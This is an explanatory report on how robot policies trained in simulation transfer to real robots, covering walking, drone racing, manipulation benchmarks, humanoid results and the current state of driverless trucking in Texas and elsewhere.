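Teacher and student training also starts with a policy, the teacher, that learns the task in simulation using privileged information. A second policy, the student, learns to copy the teacher's actions using only the readings that a real robot would have. Engineers then put only the student on the robot.

In rapid motor adaptation, by contrast, the original policy runs on the robot, and the second network copies the eight-number code instead of the actions. This works when the policy's other inputs are also available on the robot. A student that copies its teacher's actions can have completely different inputs from the teacher, so teacher-student training suits cases where the teacher knows an object's exact position and the student has to find it with a camera.

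A student that copies its teacher's movements may lose sight of a door handle if the teacher is always given the handle's position and so doesn't need to look at it. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) addresses this by training the student further in simulation with reinforcement learning. The resulting policy keeps the handle in view and recovers when its camera is in an unusual position. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid walking project that combines copying and reinforcement learning in a single training objective.

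They also describe a simpler use of privileged information. Engineers can give every fact in the simulator to the network that estimates returns, because the robot doesn't use that network after training. The policy itself trains on realistic readings from the start.

### Guessing an object's balance from a photograph

Walking robots touch the ground several times a second, so their recent motion nearly always contains information about it. But a robot that pushes an object may touch it only occasionally, and gets no new information about it between contacts. *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave a robot arm a first guess about the object from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text.

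The arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. A 143-gram metal weight, attached near the top or bottom of the T, changed the block's centre of mass and therefore how it turned when pushed. The team trained a policy in simulation that received the centre of mass as an input. For the real block, they gave GPT-5 photographs from several angles, prompted it repeatedly to estimate the centre of mass and the uncertainty of each estimate, and averaged the answers.

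During the task, ten networks also estimated the centre of mass from the latest observations and actions. The system treated their estimate as uncertain when they disagreed with each other or when each network reported high uncertainty of its own. It then combined the two sources:

θ = (θ_v/σ_v² + θ_r/σ_r²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_r²)

Here θ_v is the vision-language model's guess and σ_v its uncertainty, while θ_r and σ_r are the same quantities for the estimate from interaction. With the weight at the top, GPT-5's guess put the centre of mass 4.0 centimetres above the middle of the block, with an uncertainty of 1.4. If the networks start at 2.0 centimetres with an uncertainty of 2.8, the guess counts four times as much as their estimate, and the combined value is 3.6. If contact later moves the networks' estimate to 6.5 with an uncertainty of 0.7, their estimate counts four times as much as the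 guess, and the combined value is 6.0, compared with a true value of 6.1.

A trial succeeded if the block ended within 3 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target.

| Information about the centre of mass | Weight at top (21 trials) | Weight at bottom (24 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 90% | 96% |
| Guess and interaction combined | 57% | 100% |
| Guess only | 5% | 92% |
| Interaction only | 14% | 79% |
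| None (domain randomisation) | 24% | 79% |

With the weight at the top, the combined method succeeded 12 times and domain randomisation 5 times. The difference is promising but small enough that chance could explain part of it. The 90 percent success rate with the true centre of mass is stronger evidence that knowing it helps.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy needs both sources of information, but another of their tests makes this less certain. In that test, a policy that had practised with slightly wrong values received only the 4-centimetre guess and succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the weight at the top, compared with 10 of 12 for the combined method. The guess-only policy in the table apparently had not practised with wrong values, which may explain much of its failure.

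The combination was more useful when the guess was very bad. With a guess about 8 centimetres too low, the combined method succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while the policy that relied on the guess alone succeeded in 4. But the researchers had marked this guess as very uncertain, so the system gave it little weight. They didn't test a guess that was equally wrong but confident, which would be harder to correct.

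In a second task, the arm pushed a hammer. The combined method and domain randomisation both succeeded in all 15 trials, taking 78 and 91 seconds on average, respectively. Individual times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. Both tasks relied on motion-capture cameras to track the object, and the system estimated only one physical property.

### Further training on the physical robot

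Adaptation modules change a policy's inputs without changing its weights. Engineers can also update the weights by continuing reinforcement learning on the real robot, but this can destroy what the policy learned in simulation.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) investigates why policies trained in simulation can get worse when training continues on a real robot. It draws on more than 100 training runs on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The network that estimates each action's future reward learned from the simulator, so it overrates some actions on the real robot. Training makes the policy choose those actions more often, which takes the robot into situations that the network's training data covers even less well. The estimates then become less accurate, and the policy gets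 worse.

To fix this, the team changed the policy slowly. They updated it once for every 20 updates of the network that estimates returns, and made each policy update smaller. They also kept data from earlier training, or let the original policy run for a while before changing it, so that the new data didn't immediately dominate training. The slower updates worked on all three robots, while ordinary settings failed to improve the policy on any of them. After training only in simulation, the arm often failed to grasp the cube. After about ten minutes of real training, including the time to reset the robot, it succeeded almost every time.

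A person still had to reset each robot between attempts and watch for danger. Ten minutes is manageable for an arm that drops a cube, but a walking robot can break when it falls. Kumar and colleagues thought even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical to collect on difficult ground. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds up a humanoid learning to walk on a treadmill. Training the humanoid's whole policy went well at first but quickly collapsed, so the researchers adjusted only a compact code that the policy receives as input.

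Real data can also train a world model, in which the policy then practises without risk to the robot. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, did this with a 19-kilogram two-legged robot that had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on oiled plastic. Its original policy, trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms, failed every trial. The team collected about 30 minutes of real motion for each condition and retrained the policy in the world model. It then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Less data can still bring a partial improvement. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026), a humanoid that had failed on its first real attempts walked more upright and more smoothly after 80 to 590 seconds of data.

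### When the robot can't find out, or finds out too late

Some movements reveal little about the ground. If a robot's foot presses down with 40 newtons and pushes sideways with 8 newtons without slipping, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.2, but it could be 0.25 or 0.8. The robot can't tell which until it pushes harder sideways. A robot that moves cautiously because the ground might be slippery may therefore never detect that the ground has good grip.

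Longer recordings don't always solve the problem. In a simulated test, Dai and colleagues estimated the friction of a slippery floor from the data they had collected for retraining. Their estimate was 0.89, but the true value was 0.25, and a policy trained with that estimate failed every time. Data from a single policy can also be misleading. A world model trained on one good policy's movements predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately fell over. The team therefore collected its real data with 20 different policies.

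Even informative motion takes time to collect. A glass pushed off a 75-centimetre table reaches the floor in about 0.39 seconds, less than the half second of motion history that rapid motor adaptation uses. A hand can start gently and tighten its grip when an object slips, but only if it detects the slip before dropping the object. In the block-pushing task, Wang and colleagues attribute many failures of the policy without a guess to its first few pushes. Its estimate started near the middle of the training range, and before it could correct the estimate, it pushed the block into positions it hadn't practised. In one run of the combined method, the estimate took about 40 seconds to reach the true value, as long as an average trial.

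An adaptation module also learns only from the variations in its training. The A1's simulated motors varied in strength by 10 percent either way, so its training never included a locked leg, and the module would probably misidentify one. The A1 still managed some stairs and loads that its training had left out. Even a wrong estimate can lead to a useful response, such as pushing harder.

Training a policy on a condition doesn't guarantee that it will succeed under that condition. Dai and colleagues trained a version of rapid motor adaptation with simulated loads of up to 20 kilograms. With a 15-kilogram load in a second simulator, this policy completed 70 percent of its walking segments, compared with 97 percent for the policy retrained for that load. Ordinary randomisation over the same wide range produced a robot that walked on its knees.

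A robot could retrain only when something has gone wrong. The wheeled robot with the broken axle, which Yu and Liu retrained in a simulator as it drove, compared its recent motion with normal motion and started retraining only when the two differed enough. This kind of detector can miss a fault that develops slowly, because such a fault changes little from one moment to the next. Changes to the policy also last until further training reverses them, so a robot that has learned to drive with a broken axle may drive badly after someone repairs the axle.

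## Which robot skills transfer from simulation and which do not

Robots that can walk or fly in simulation can now usually do so in the real world. Robots that handle objects with fingers still fail much more often when they move from simulation to reality. Many household tasks defeat robots even in simulation, so differences between simulation and reality can't be the main reason for those failures.

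### Walking on rough ground

The four-legged robot ANYmal was one of the first strong successes in transferring walking from simulation to the real world. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher policy in simulation, then trained a student policy to imitate it. The teacher received the shape of the simulated ground, its friction and the forces on the robot's feet, while the student received only a history of joint and body readings, without camera images. The training program adjusted the hills and steps to keep them challenging but passable for the current policy.

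The policy was trained in simulation only on hard ground, but with no further training it let the real robot walk through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. Two ANYmals also used the policy in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose rules forbade people to help the robots physically. The policy did not fail in four one-hour missions. A few hours are too few to establish a very low failure rate, but the contest was a harder test than most because the researchers did not choose the ground.

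Robots trained to walk in simulation still encounter surfaces that nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every floor but tripped on a rough carpet with extremely high friction, after which the company bought many carpets.

### Racing against human champions

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. Swift carried its own camera, motion sensors and computer. A neural network found the gates in the camera image, which helped the drone estimate its position. The policy then turned that estimate into thrust and turning commands.

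The policy learned to race in simulation. The team then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

Swift won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each of the three pilots. It set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still do at least this well about a fifth of the time, so the races are stronger evidence that it flew at the champions' level than that it was better than them.

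It also helped that Swift knew the course in advance and that the room looked the same as it had during preparation. Human pilots can often keep flying after a crash if their drone still works, but Swift had not learned to do that.

### Humanoids that run and dance

Humanoid robots improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than the human world record. A year earlier, the best robot took more than 20 seconds. In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed spins, jumps and backflips in a televised show.

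Simulation is a standard way to train such movements, as Gao and colleagues did for their athletic humanoid. But a race time also depends on the motors, and dancing robots repeat a routine on a floor their engineers know. These results are therefore much better evidence of how well a humanoid can balance and move than of how it would cope in an unfamiliar building. Videos from the Games also include many spectacular failures, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

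It is also unclear which methods help skills transfer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Reality Gap* that researchers had tried these methods on different robots, which made it hard to tell which ones mattered. The paper compares several, including randomisation, memory and simulated delay, on a single humanoid.

### Handling objects

Manipulation, the handling of objects, has a more mixed record. Some of the best evidence comes from projects that measured the same skill in simulation and in the real world, such as *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot arm learned to fit parts together. The table lists it alongside walking and manipulation projects from earlier sections.

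| Skill | Project | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at a commanded speed | Hwangbo and colleagues | Speed off by about 1.1% | Speed off by 2.2% |
| Pushing a puck with an arm | Peng and colleagues | 91% success | 89% success |
| Inserting one part into another | Tang and colleagues | At least 80% success on each of 80 assemblies | Similar or better on those tested |
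| Tasks with a robot hand | *UniBYD* | Over 95% success | 62% success |
| Turning a block within a hand | OpenAI, 2018 | Median of 50 targets | Median of 13 targets |

The gap is small for the arms but large for the hands. But the projects differ in almost every other way, and researchers tend to publish policies that worked, so the table can't give an average failure rate for robotics.

Skills that involve cloth and cables are harder to judge in simulation. In the simulator tests described earlier, some of the largest errors were in fast-moving cloth, so a simulated success rate for folding laundry would be a poor predictor of the real one. Recent results on soft objects come mostly from policies that were also trained on data from real robots.

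Gemini Robotics 2 is a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures. Real humanoids with five-fingered hands succeeded in 44 percent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, 40 percent with a ziplock bag and 32 percent with a dustpan. A two-armed robot with two-fingered grippers achieved 74.2 percent on general picking and placing.

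Some household skills transfer from simulation alone. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* describes MolmoBot, which moves objects and opens drawers and doors on real robots without training on any real data. Ranjay Krishna, a director at Ai2, the research institute that built it, says the gap between simulation and reality shrinks when the simulated rooms, objects and camera positions vary far more. Picking up a cup or opening a drawer also leaves much more room for error than tying a knot.

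### Goldberg's three factors

Ken Goldberg, the roboticist who discussed the pushed pencil, offers an explanation for this pattern on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He sorts tasks by how many ways things can move, how much error the task tolerates, and how hard it is to perceive what is happening.

A system's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A rigid cup has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. A hand with fingers has about 20. If a policy had to try ten settings of each, there would be a million combinations for the cup and about a hundred billion billion for the hand. Even a crude model of a cable, made of 20 straight links, has 43 degrees of freedom, three for the position of one end and two for the direction of each link.

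Tolerance of error reduces how much of this enormous space a policy has to learn. Goldberg says a walking robot can use roughly the same step on many different arrangements of pebbles. A hand cracking an egg cannot reuse a motion so freely. He is unimpressed by robots that only pick up an egg, because eggs withstand squeezing very well. Cracking one and getting the yolk out is much harder, because the shell breaks, the contents flow and a small slip ruins the result.

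Perception is easiest when objects are opaque, still and clearly different from their background. Goldberg's hard cases include traffic, where everything moves, and surgery, where the patient breathes and wet tissue reflects light. He ranks drones and four-legged robots among the easier problems, package handling as harder because it involves contact, and surgery among the hardest.

A result from Gemini Robotics 2 nearly isolates the effect of tolerance. The same five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in only 36 percent of the time. The number of joints and the kind of object were the same, but the robot has to line up the threads to screw a bulb in, whereas a bulb already in its socket starts out aligned. The published percentages for these hands are all multiples of four, which is consistent with 25 attempts per task. Even with that few attempts,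 a difference of 23 successes to 9 would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Cases that do not fit

The number of joints predicts much less than Goldberg's account suggests. A common version of the Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, more than a typical robot hand, yet humanoids run and do backflips while robot hands struggle with bags. Goldberg partly allows for this, noting that neural networks can compress images into very few numbers and suggesting that movements might be compressible too. Running probably is compressible, because the joints move together in a repeating pattern.

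Drone racing and assembly skills both transferred from simulation, even though these tasks tolerate little error. A racing drone that misses its line by the width of a gate post may crash, and a part that is slightly out of place won't go in. In each case, engineers had removed much of the uncertainty beforehand, by fixing the course for the drone and by giving the arm a rigid part to fit into a known socket. The drone also avoids the contact forces that simulators get wrong, because it touches nothing when it flies well.

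Some manipulation tasks have turned out to be easier than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after people had steered a robot through each task hundreds of times. This suggests that today's robots can handle some delicate contact, but it isn't evidence against the reality gap, because the robot learned from real rather than simulated contact.

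A simulator can also be wrong about how people behave, and none of the three factors predicts the failures that result. Understanding Robots describes a warehouse robot that Fetch Robotics tested in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference had a huge effect on how well the company's algorithms performed. Goldberg's account is still a good guide to which physical movements are difficult, and tolerance is its most useful part.

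### 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version of Google DeepMind's model on 10 November 2026. Its 96 percent success rate on working Mercedes-Benz production lines drew attention. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays, in the order each vehicle needed. This job was simpler than assembling car components, which is how UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes it.

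This is good evidence that a humanoid can do a narrow, repetitive job with rigid parts in a real factory, though it was a pilot at two plants, in Hungary and Germany, and the company measured the result itself. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. The 96 percent figure therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to kitchens, or even to other jobs in the same factory.

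Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that the models trained on real demonstrations and thousands of simulated trials built from filmed scenes, then improved during several weeks of further training. The robot's results therefore don't measure sim-to-real transfer. Apptronik, which makes the robot, says it lost little performance in the move to the factory, but the gap between simulated and real performance can't be calculated without a simulated score for the same task.

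What the 96 percent success rate means in practice depends on what counts as a success. If it applies to each bracket, and errors are independent and stay uncorrected, a tray of ten comes out right only 66 percent of the time. Apollo 2 could correct some gaps in the trays by itself, so the share of correct trays might be higher.

The precision of a measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates compatible with a result. If a robot succeeds in 90 percent of 70 runs, the interval is 80.5 to 95.9 percent. For 96 successes in 100 attempts, it is about 90 to 99 percent, and for 960 in 1,000, it is about 95 to 97 percent.

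Google DeepMind also reports that success rates in its laboratory rose by 30 to 100 percent over earlier versions, depending on the task. These appear to be relative increases. If so, a robot that used to succeed at a task 40 percent of the time would now succeed 52 to 80 percent of the time, a large improvement but still far below what a factory or a family would accept.

### 61 out of 100 in simulation

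In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can Language Models Drive a Humanoid Robot?* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 test episodes with a virtual Unitree G1. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each language model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and were then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting.

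Success rates varied enormously between tasks, which the average does not show. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse. Those four tasks, with ten episodes each, account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. None of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts.

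A different choice of tasks would have produced a different score. Understanding Robots found the same problem in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. An earlier Astra model struggled with precise movements but briefly led the benchmark because many tasks, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, rewarded general knowledge.

The 61 successes show that a language model can plan for a robot and use a controller that somebody else built, but the score is not a real-world success rate because the tests used no physical robot. Anthropic similarly found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller.

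Real robots may still be able to do tasks that simulated robots fail. Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* covers a four-minute video in which a humanoid from the company Figure unloads and reloads a real dishwasher. Its software was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and with reinforcement learning in simulation. One video from one kitchen can't establish a success rate, since the robot may have failed many times before the recorded run. But it does show that a physical robot can do the chore with a policy trained for it.

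The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that robots fail at 88 percent of household tasks, because the figure comes from simulation. The best systems complete nearly 90 percent of tasks in a benchmark called RLBench but only 12.4 percent in BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 household activities. The difference shows that long, varied chores are much harder than short ones, but it does not measure transfer because both benchmarks are simulated. Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* mistakenly presents it as a contrast between laboratory and real conditions.

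Long chores are hard partly because errors accumulate. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test of complete jobs such as preparing a drink. The best language model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80 steps when each began from a prepared position. At that rate, a job with five independent steps would succeed about 6 percent of the time. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 full jobs when controlling a simulated robot's body. Fable completed five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead.

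### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate counts failures without weighing them. Suppose one robot fails in 4 percent of attempts, and each failure costs a worker ten seconds. That comes to 0.4 seconds per attempt. Another robot fails in only 1 percent of attempts, but one failure in ten jams the production line for half an hour, while the others cost ten seconds each. Its average cost is

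0.001 × 1,800 + 0.009 × 10 = 1.89 seconds per attempt

The robot with the 99 percent success rate therefore loses nearly five times as much time on average. If one of its rare failures could injure someone, average time lost would be the wrong measure.

In a separate experiment on damage, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them, including Astra, still broke it at least once. A robot that smashes a dish gets the same score in an ordinary pass-or-fail test as one that never reaches it.

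Google DeepMind reports safety results separately. In its evaluations, the new model's rate of completing tasks safely rose by 33 percent with obstacles nearby and by 43 percent with people nearby. If these are relative increases, a rise of 43 percent could mean going from 10 to about 14 percent or from 60 to about 86, so readers can't tell from the increase alone how often the robot still does something unsafe. Engineers would also need to know how serious the unsafe actions were, such as whether the robot brushed against someone's sleeve or hit them with a metal bracket.

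## Where driverless trucks operate and where people still drive

Self-driving trucks have largely succeeded on highways, at least on a small number of routes in the southern United States. Most companies that run heavy trucks on highways have barely tried to run them without a driver on local roads, so the common claim that self-driving trucks have failed there is doubtful.

A long freight trip has three parts. The first mile is the local trip from the shipper, the middle mile is the long haul between depots, and the last mile is the local trip to the receiver. Despite its name, the middle mile can be 1,000 miles long. In the hub-to-hub model, a human driver takes a loaded trailer to a depot near the highway, a self-driving truck hauls it to another depot, and a second human driver delivers it.

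A truck is driverless if nobody on board drives or supervises, and supervised if a person on board can take over. Companies call both kinds autonomous, so their announcements are easy to misread. For example, trucks running PlusAI's software already haul paid freight in Texas, but with a safety driver on board, according to Business News This Week's *PlusAI and T2 Partner on Autonomous Trucks in Japan*.

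### Aurora's highway routes

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. By January 2026 its trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles, nearly three times the total in early October, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By April they had passed 370,000, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

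These are still small numbers for trucking. Aurora's driverless trucks for the carrier Werner each average more than 4,000 miles a week, and at that pace one truck would cover 370,000 miles in less than two years. Only about 7 percent of the more than 5.3 million commercial miles Aurora had driven by the end of April were driverless.

Aurora expanded its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its trucks are designed to drive in, in stages. Jacobs describes the order in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. The first software release covered only daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later releases added night driving and the road west to El Paso, and then the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. A truck drives that last route in about 15 hours, while a lone human driver may drive for only 11 hours before a 10-hour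 rest. In May 2026, Aurora was still preparing a release for heavier rain and the full range of construction zones on its highways.

Aurora counted 12 routes in May and 10 driverless routes in July, when it announced its second generation of trucks (Aurora, 2026). The figures are probably consistent, because Aurora seems to count each direction as a separate route and the 12 included supervised runs both ways between Dallas and Oklahoma City.

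### Who rides in the cab

Early in 2026, Aurora had 30 self-driving trucks, 10 of them driverless, and Jacobs reports that many of the trucks still carried a human observer. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that the truck maker Paccar had asked for observers a couple of weeks after the 2025 launch. Aurora said at the time that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. It also said that the observer would not drive and that Aurora's own tests showed nobody was needed on board. In July 2026, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company did not yet plan to take people out of its autonomous trucks.

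Aurora counts trips with an observer as driverless, which is fair in that the software does all the driving. But the 370,000 miles are weaker evidence than the same distance with an empty cab would be, because a person at the controls could still act in an emergency.

The second-generation trucks, built by a different manufacturer, International, are meant to run without observers. Their hardware costs less and is designed to last a million miles, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that by late October, Aurora had built more than 20 trucks that were about to join the fleet. Aurora expected to be building 20 a week by early December and to operate 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Four weeks at that rate would add only 80 trucks,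 so the year-end target looks hard to meet.

### Kodiak's oilfield trucks and its Houston plan

Kodiak AI, a Californian company, has run trucks on private roads with nobody in the cab since December 2024. The trucks belong to Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of West Texas. Atlas had 20 of these trucks by the end of 2025, according to Kodiak AI's *Kodiak Begins Hauling Freight Autonomously With Roehl Transport* (2026).

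On public highways, Kodiak's trucks are still supervised. Since April 2026, they have made four round trips a week between Dallas and Houston, hauling freight for the carrier Roehl. In September, they began running a 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*.

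Kodiak plans to remove the observer from its Dallas–Houston trucks by the end of 2026, but appears not to have done so by early December. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its trucks were already completing the run without the observer taking control.

The company also publishes a readiness figure for its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is acceptably safe in a particular domain. The figure measures the share of claims and evidence that are materially complete, not the share of situations the truck can handle. It was 93 percent in early September (Kodiak AI, 2026) and 96 percent at the end of that month, but the last few items may be the hardest to finish.

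Even driverless highway trips have taken longer to start than the companies expected. In January 2024, Kodiak and Aurora planned to begin them between Dallas and Houston that year, according to Axios' *Driverless 18-wheelers coming to Dallas* (2024). Texas had allowed vehicles without a human operator since 2017, and a Kodiak spokesperson said the company chose the route partly for its generally good weather. Aurora started a few months late, and Kodiak will be about two years late if it meets its current date.

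### How McLane divides the work

At McLane, for example, a large American distributor that supplies restaurants, Aurora's trucks carry goods between distribution centres, and McLane's own drivers take them to the restaurants. Aurora began carrying some of these loads without a driver in early 2026. Susan Adzick, president of McLane's restaurant business, said the arrangement keeps her drivers on "the critical last mile", where they also meet customers.

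Other carriers describe similar plans. According to Aurora, Value Truck intends to use Aurora's trucks from Dallas to Laredo and from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which would free Value Truck's own drivers for local freight. Richard Stocking, head of the carrier Hirschbach, expects the software to drive the longer, less desirable routes.

These companies assigned local delivery to people from the start, for reasons that include unloading and customer service as well as driving. None reports trying driverless local delivery and giving it up.

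### Have trucks failed off the highway?

Aurora's trucks already drive on some local roads. In Houston, they cover seven miles of surface streets on their way to and from the highway. This stretch is short and fixed, so engineers can study it in advance, but it has lower speeds and more complicated traffic than highways usually do.

Delivering to a customer's own site is a further step. In spring 2026, Aurora and Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the truck maker's self-driving division, began supervised runs between Dallas and Oklahoma City for a Volvo customer, with stops at customer sites. Sasko Cuklev of Volvo said these end-to-end trips need more operational precision and integration. Aurora described the runs as preparation for driverless service. Neither company has said how many trucks are involved.

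A supervisor's presence there doesn't show that the software can't manage the streets. Volvo does not plan to run its autonomous trucks driverless anywhere until the first quarter of 2027, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*. Aurora has also begun supervised tests at weigh stations and truck stops, where staff fuel the truck after it has driven itself into position. It is preparing to deliver to the sites of the carriers Hirschbach, Werner and Detmar, and to drive inside their yards. In May it expected trips between customer facilities to bring in most of its 2026 revenue, a forecast it would be unlikely to make if it had tried such trips and failed.

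Waabi, a Canadian company, doesn't use hubs. Its trucks carry cement from Dallas to a data centre that the developer Crusoe is building in West Texas, over highways and ordinary city streets, according to iXBT's *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026). Waabi announced the project on 2 December 2026 and plans to go driverless in 2027, at first with Volvo trucks. It hasn't disclosed how many trucks it uses or whether a safety driver rides in them, though one probably does, since the company hasn't yet started driverless operations. The project therefore gives no evidence yet of how well the software handles the last part of the trip alone.

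Kodiak's oilfield trucks operate with no one on board, far from any highway. But private roads have few of the pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars that make city deliveries difficult, so success there is weak evidence that the trucks could handle those deliveries. On public roads, Kodiak has chosen to prioritize highways, which its founder, Don Burnette, discusses in FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

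Smaller vehicles have made more progress on city streets. Gatik runs box trucks, which are much shorter than a tractor with a trailer, on fixed routes between warehouses and shops. In 2021 it began driving a seven-mile route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, with nobody behind the wheel. This was a middle-mile job because the goods went from one Walmart building to another, but the truck drove through ordinary town traffic, so middle-mile driving is not always highway driving.

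In China, Neolix and Zelos make small electric delivery vans that have no cab. The vans carry parcels through city streets, typically from a courier company's depot to a neighbourhood collection point, while staff watch remotely and can help if a van gets stuck. By late 2025 each company had put thousands of vans into service, far more than the total number of driverless heavy trucks in the United States. The vans are slower and much lighter than heavy trucks, so a mistake usually does less harm. A person often still carries the parcel from the collection point to the door.

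TuSimple was one of two older companies that attempted complete trips with heavy trucks. In December 2021, it sent a truck with nobody on board about 80 miles from a rail yard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution centre near Phoenix. The truck drove on surface streets as well as highways, with escort vehicles ahead and behind. TuSimple later wound down its American business, so the demonstration never became a regular service.

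Starsky Robotics used software to drive its trucks on the highway and had people in an office drive them by remote control on the local roads at either end. The company planned to use remote drivers from the beginning, so its use of them doesn't show that the software had failed on local roads. In 2019 one of its trucks drove about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody on board. The company closed in 2020 after it failed to raise more money.

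| Operation | Vehicle | Roads off the highway | Who drives there | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Houston | Heavy truck | Seven miles of surface streets | Software, sometimes with an observer | In service |
| Aurora and Volvo, Oklahoma City | Heavy truck | Roads to customer sites | Software, supervised | Preparing for driverless service |
| Waabi, West Texas | Heavy truck | City streets | Software, probably supervised | Driverless service planned for 2027 |
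| Kodiak, Permian Basin | Heavy truck | Private oilfield roads | Software, empty cab | In service since 2024 |
| Gatik, Bentonville | Box truck | Town streets | Software, nobody at the wheel | Began in 2021 |
| Neolix and Zelos, China | Small van | City streets | Software, with remote help | Thousands in service |
| TuSimple, Arizona | Heavy truck | Surface streets | Software, empty cab | Demonstrated in 2021, then ended |
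| Starsky, Florida | Heavy truck | Local roads | Remote human drivers | Company closed in 2020 |

None of these is a clear case of a company that tried driverless local trucking and gave up because the software couldn't drive well enough. For heavy trucks, driverless local driving is much better described as "not yet attempted at scale" than as "failed". But companies rarely publicise trials that go badly, and the operators in the table don't publish how often a supervisor has to take over on local streets, so some of them may have found those streets harder than they admit.

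### Is the safety record long enough?

Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its software in its first 370,000 driverless miles. This does not rule out collisions that Aurora blames on others, so the claim is narrower than the "perfect safety record" that Jacobs describes.

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, even when another driver was at fault. It publishes the reports, but they don't include the number of miles each fleet has driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. A company with ten reports may be safer than one with two if it drives a hundred times as far.

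Serious failures have also happened on the highway. In April 2022, a supervised TuSimple truck on an Arizona interstate suddenly turned left and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. The truck had carried out a steering command that was more than two minutes old. TuSimple attributed this to human error in restarting the system.

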